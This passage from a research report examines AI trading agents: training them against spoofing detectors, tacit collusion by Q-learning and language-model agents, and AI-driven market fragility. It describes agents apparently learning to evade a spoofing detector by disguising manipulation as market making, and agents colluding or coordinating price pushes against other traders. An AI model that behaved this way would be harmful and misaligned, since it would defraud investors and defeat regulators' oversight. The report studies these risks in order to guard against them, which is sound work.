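Firms also have duties that apply even if no one proves manipulation. EU rules require them to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour and for any contribution to disorderly trading. In the US, people who develop trading algorithms must register as securities traders and follow the industry's conduct rules. In the Citigroup case, a UK regulator penalised the firm for carelessness without finding that it had deliberately disrupted the market.

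Hall argued that managers are responsible for what their trading algorithms do. He said a manager who relies on a simplified explanation of a complex model is not excused if the model behaves differently from the explanation, because the manager chose the complex model. That standard gives firms a reason to look for manipulation before a regulator does, whereas under a rule based on intent alone, a firm might be safer not knowing what its agent had learned.

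### Training agents not to manipulate

The simplest remedy is to remove the actions an agent would need to manipulate the market. Byrd's agent could not spoof when it had no way to place and cancel waiting orders. But honest market makers need to cancel orders when prices change, and Mizuta's program manipulated the market without cancelling anything.

Fines could also deter spoofing. In Cartea's (2020) model, an investor spoofs less as the expected fine rises, and stops altogether if it is large enough. A learning agent would respond this way only if its training included the fine. If it is rewarded only for trading profit, it won't learn from a fine that the firm receives two years later.

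Byrd instead trained a neural network to detect spoofing from a trader's last 20 order actions, using examples from the hand-written spoofing strategy. The detector gave a score between 0 and 1, which Byrd used to shrink the reward for suspicious profits. If the agent made $1,000 and the detector's score was 0.8, it received a reward of 200. In a second version, the detector scored each possible action before the agent chose, which made the agent less likely to choose suspicious ones.

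Without the detector, the agent in this comparison made about $62,000 a day. Reshaping the reward cut that to about $20,000, and screening its actions cut it to about $22,000, roughly a third of the original profit in each case. The average detector score fell from 0.755 to 0.072 with the reshaped reward and 0.043 with screening. The agent also no longer had the rare, very large losses that Byrd thought came from other traders accidentally accepting its false orders.

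Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to profit without spoofing, but the other traders' losses leave some doubt. The order-book traders lost about $757,000 a day to the unrestricted agent, about $85,000 to the agents trained with the detector, and less than $2,000 when the agent could not spoof. The retrained agents might have found an honest way to beat the order-book traders, or a form of manipulation that the detector missed. Byrd acknowledged that this method can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises, and recommended using several detectors together.

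Hall's idea of training agents on the regulators' rule book is based on a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, which trained a language model to judge and revise its own answers against written principles. Regulators or exchanges could require firms to include their rules in the principles used to train trading agents. Firms would have to adapt the rules to their own models, update the training when problems appeared, and repeat it so that the agents did not forget the rules.

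This is easier for an agent built on a language model, which can read a rule and compare a planned trade with it. An agent that takes in only prices and orders cannot do that, so someone would have to turn "misleading signal" into a number it could learn from, which would require something like Byrd's detector.

Hall also worried that an agent might learn to avoid getting caught rather than to comply. Training against a detector carries this risk because an agent earns the same reward for behaving honestly as for manipulating in a way the detector misses. Such disguise is possible in principle, since *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a model learned to make spoofing look like legitimate market making. However, Byrd, describing what appears to be the same research, says that the training rewarded evasion.

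Firms could check for this by reserving some detectors for testing only. They could also measure how much other simulated traders lose when the agent is present. In Byrd's experiment, those losses were a warning sign even though the detector's scores were low.

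## Do trading algorithms learn to collude, and does it weaken markets?

In simulated markets, trading algorithms learn to keep their profits above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Critics object that many of these algorithms have simply failed to learn how to compete. The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations, not financial markets.

### Why a rival might hold back

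Two market makers each earn 6 a day by quoting customers poor prices. Either could undercut the other and earn 10 for one day. The other would then cut its own prices, and both would earn 4 a day from then on. A market maker that undercuts therefore gains 4 on the first day and loses 2 on every later day.

Suppose a firm values each day's profit at two-thirds of the previous day's. The future losses from defecting are worth 1.33, 0.89, 0.59 and so on, which add up to exactly 4. This equals the immediate gain, so the firm is indifferent. A more patient firm keeps cooperating. If δ is the value of a day's profit relative to the previous day's, cooperation holds when 6/(1 − δ) is at least 10 + 4δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least two-thirds.

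Researchers usually measure collusion as (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit), which is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the two firms earn 5.6 a day on average, they score (5.6 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 0.8.

Most of the recent work starts from a 2020 paper by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Their simulated sellers, which used Q-learning and could see each other's past prices, learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a price cut with a temporary price war. The simulated market had no random shocks or private information, whereas traders in a financial market usually see only the price, not who moved it.

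### A simulated market with informed traders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied the question in a model of a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Hall cited an earlier version in his speech. In each period, a few speculators learn what a short-lived asset is worth and decide how much to trade. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Other investors ignore the news and buy whenever the price is below the asset's average value. A market maker sets the price, trying to avoid both pricing errors and a large inventory.

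The speculators would each earn more if they both bought less. For example, if an asset turns out to be worth 12 more than average and each unit bought raises its price by 1, two competing speculators buy 4 units each, so the price rises by 8 and each earns 16. If they colluded, they would buy 3 units each, the price would rise by only 6, and each would earn 18. But if one speculator sticks to 3 units, the other can earn 20.25 by buying 4.5, leaving the first with 13.5.

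Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that used Q-learning, as Byrd's spoofing agent did. Each program's estimates form a table, with one entry for each order size in each situation (the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value). After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

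Here α, set at 0.01, is the weight on new experience, and ρ, set at 0.95, is the value of next period's profit relative to this period's. If the old estimate is 100, the trade earns 24 and the best estimate in the next situation is also 100, the new estimate is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (24 + 0.95 × 100) = 100.19. The program usually chooses the order with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as training goes on. It has no information about its rivals or how the market works.

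With two programs and very little noise, the average score over 1,000 simulations was about 0.75, but profits were only about 10% above the competitive level because a cartel has little to gain in this market. In the example, a cartel earns an eighth more than two competitors do, and a score of 0.75 means that each speculator buys 3.5 units and earns 17.5 instead of 16.

### Punishment and excess caution

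In quiet markets, the programs learned to punish each other. While they were still choosing orders at random, they estimated that large orders were profitable. Once they all settled on large orders, profits fell and so did those estimates. The programs then learned that small orders earned more when the last price move had been modest. Small orders kept price moves modest, so this condition kept recurring. After a large price move, the programs returned to large orders for a while, which worked as a punishment although nobody had designed it as one.

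Dou and colleagues tested this by forcing one program to trade more for a single period. That program earned more than usual and its rival earned less. In the next period, both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, the score dropped to zero.

In noisy markets, the programs reached similar profits through a learning error. A program might place a large order just as the noise traders are buying too, and lose heavily. It then lowers its estimate for large orders and stops placing them, so the estimate is never corrected. If it is lucky, it keeps placing large orders until average results correct the estimate. Large orders are more exposed to noise, so the programs wrongly abandon them more often than small ones. Each program could earn more by trading more, but each also gains when the others trade less. When the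 researchers forced one program to trade more in this market, its rival didn't react.

In quiet markets, programs that gave more weight to future profit colluded more, as expected when undercutting raises profit now but reduces it later. In noisy markets, that weight made little difference because collusion there did not depend on a threat of retaliation.

Punishment was the main explanation only when the standard deviation of noise orders was below about 3 units. For comparison, the model's formulas imply that a typical speculator's order was over 100 units. Excess caution was the main explanation when the standard deviation was above about 20 units. Few real markets are likely to be quiet enough for punishment to be the main explanation, so excess caution looks like the more realistic danger. The evidence is less clear for noise levels between 3 and 20 units. The 2025 paper reports some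 excess profit at every level of noise, but Goldstein (2026) says in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a summary of the same research, that the programs do not collude at intermediate levels.

### What happens to prices and liquidity

However the programs reached high profits, more collusion came with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and lower liquidity. In the example, at a score of 0.75, the price rises by 7 instead of 8 when the asset's value rises by 12, so the pricing error grows from 4 to 5. The paper measures informativeness as the variance of speculators' orders relative to that of noise orders, and cutting each speculator's order from 4 units to 3.5 lowers that ratio by 23%.

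The liquidity result is weaker than it looks. The paper's measure of liquidity depends on how much inventory market makers take on when noise orders change, not on price impact. In the quiet market, the model's formulas imply that liquidity is about 30% lower at a score of 0.75 than under competition. But in both cases, market makers take on less than a millionth of a unit when orders rise by one unit, because the investors who ignore news absorb the rest, and price impact hardly changes.

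The speculators' profits come from those investors' losses. In the quiet market, each speculator earned about 54 per period, and the investors lost about 108 in total. If the speculators had competed, the investors would have lost roughly 98.

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) provide more direct evidence on liquidity. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, they let Q-learning programs act as market makers and set the prices at which customers could trade. The programs learned to protect themselves against better-informed customers, but they still charged more than the competitive price. The markup was larger when the profits they learned from were noisier, and in an earlier version of the paper, it shrank as more market makers competed.

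These programs kept no record of past prices, so they could not have learned to punish a rival for undercutting. Colliard, in *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, explains that the programs stop exploring too soon and settle for prices that seem most profitable. The gap between their buying and selling prices also widened more when the risk of facing informed customers rose than it narrowed when that risk fell. If real market makers behaved this way, trading could stay expensive after a shock had passed.

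### Language models as sellers

Language models can skip the long training because they start with some knowledge of how competition works. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had them set prices for competing sellers. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, apparently in part to avoid price wars. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions changed prices substantially.

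*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) moved closer to trading than earlier work by studying language models as sellers in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. The models colluded more when they could message each other, but collusion through messages is explicit rather than tacit.

Collusion may be hard to sustain when traders differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion between language models weakens when the agents are less alike. In a theoretical model, *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) found that even one person setting prices by hand could lower them. Financial markets have many kinds of trader, so both results are reasons to doubt that collusion in a simulation with agents of the same kind would also occur in a real market.

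### Collusion, or a failure to learn?

Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive results may come from too little exploration rather than clever strategy. This explanation fits Colliard's market makers and Dou's noisy markets well. Dou and colleagues accept that excess caution may not count as collusion by Calvano's standard, but reply that it does much the same damage. Customers overpay either way, but the distinction matters to regulators because it determines the remedy. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent punishment but make excess caution worse.

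Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that the result also depends on how an algorithm learns. The programs described above update only the estimated value of the action they took. If a program also calculates what its other options would have earned, prices can end up much closer to the competitive level. Dou and colleagues object that this requires precise knowledge of the market. That is a fair objection to calculating those earnings exactly, but trading firms do estimate price impact, and even a rough estimate would help a program correct for having stopped placing large orders too soon.

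Training time is a more serious problem. In 2022, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined the algorithm Calvano and colleagues used and saw no immediate reason for alarm. Dou's simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second, the shortest run would take more than three years of ordinary trading days and the longest about 8,500 years, and no market stays the same for that long.

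Dou and colleagues answer that firms train algorithms in simulators before using them. This solves the problem of time, but the programs in the study learned alongside the rivals they later faced. A firm training alone would have to guess how its competitors' algorithms behave, and collusion learned against a copy of its own program might break down against a competitor's.

The study partly addresses the objection that its traders are too few and too similar. The results held when the programs put different weights on new experience, and when the market maker also used Q-learning. The score fell as speculators were added, up to a maximum of nine, although in the quiet market it began to fall only once there were four. The programs are still variations on one type of algorithm, and a large bond or share market has far more participants.

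### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu looked for the effect in real prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, published in 2024. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations around 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its price.

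After stations adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. This pattern is hard to explain if the software merely helped each station predict demand or cut costs, since a station with no competitors should have gained too.

The researchers could not see inside the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts, had failed to learn to compete or had followed rules people wrote. Collusion is also easier among petrol stations than in financial markets. Each station has a handful of visible rivals selling nearly the same product, and prices are public. A trader faces many rivals, often anonymous, and new ones can arrive within seconds.

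### Why competition law may not reach it

Competition law generally prohibits agreements, not high prices as such. In the US, section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. The EU and the UK prohibit agreements and "concerted practices", a broader term that still requires coordination between firms. A firm may lawfully watch its rivals and adapt to what they do. If two banks independently buy trading programs that learn to quote poor prices, there may be no message, meeting or shared plan for an investigator to find.

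Goldstein argues that the rule made sense for people because regulators believed they would struggle to sustain collusion without communicating. Algorithms may be able to sustain it without communicating. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word doesn't fit programs without one. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning profits above the competitive level when each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown is right about ordinary usage, but his point also shows the gap in the law, since customers can lose money whether or not anyone made an agreement.

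The law can still apply to firms that coordinate through software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords had shared confidential data through it. Trading firms that pooled data or instructions through a common supplier could face a similar case. Firms whose programs had separately learned to collude would be much harder to pursue.

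### From poor liquidity to market stress

Collusion could make a shock worse. Speculators who collude buy less of an underpriced asset, so a fund that has to sell its bonds finds fewer buyers and the price falls further. If each unit sold lowers the price by 0.12 instead of 0.1, a forced sale of 50 units cuts the price by 6 instead of 5. The larger drop could push another fund past its limit.

Colluding agents won't necessarily try to provoke a shock. Collusion by market makers could even discourage an agent from provoking one, because their markups make its trades more expensive. In the earlier example of an agent that pushes a fund into selling, raising the trading cost from 0.5 to 1 per unit increases the chance of success the agent needs to break even from one in five to two in five.

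Two other simulations come closer to the Bank of England's fear. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) had Q-learning traders choose whether to join a speculative attack, which pays off only if enough of them take part. The traders could learn to attack together even with no information about the state of the economy. People in a comparable experiment, who knew what an attack would pay, attacked only 12% of the time. But Yang gave the traders attacking as one of their two options, so they did not discover how to cause a crisis.

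*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents that could plan ahead traded alongside trend-followers, investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. When there was enough trend-following, the agents learned, without communicating, to push the price up or down together and then unwind their positions at a profit. This made the market markedly more fragile. The agents profited from trend-followers, as in Mizuta's experiment, rather than from borrowers forced to sell. But an agent that can profit by starting a fall among trend-followers has learned much of what it would need to exploit a fund close to its limit.
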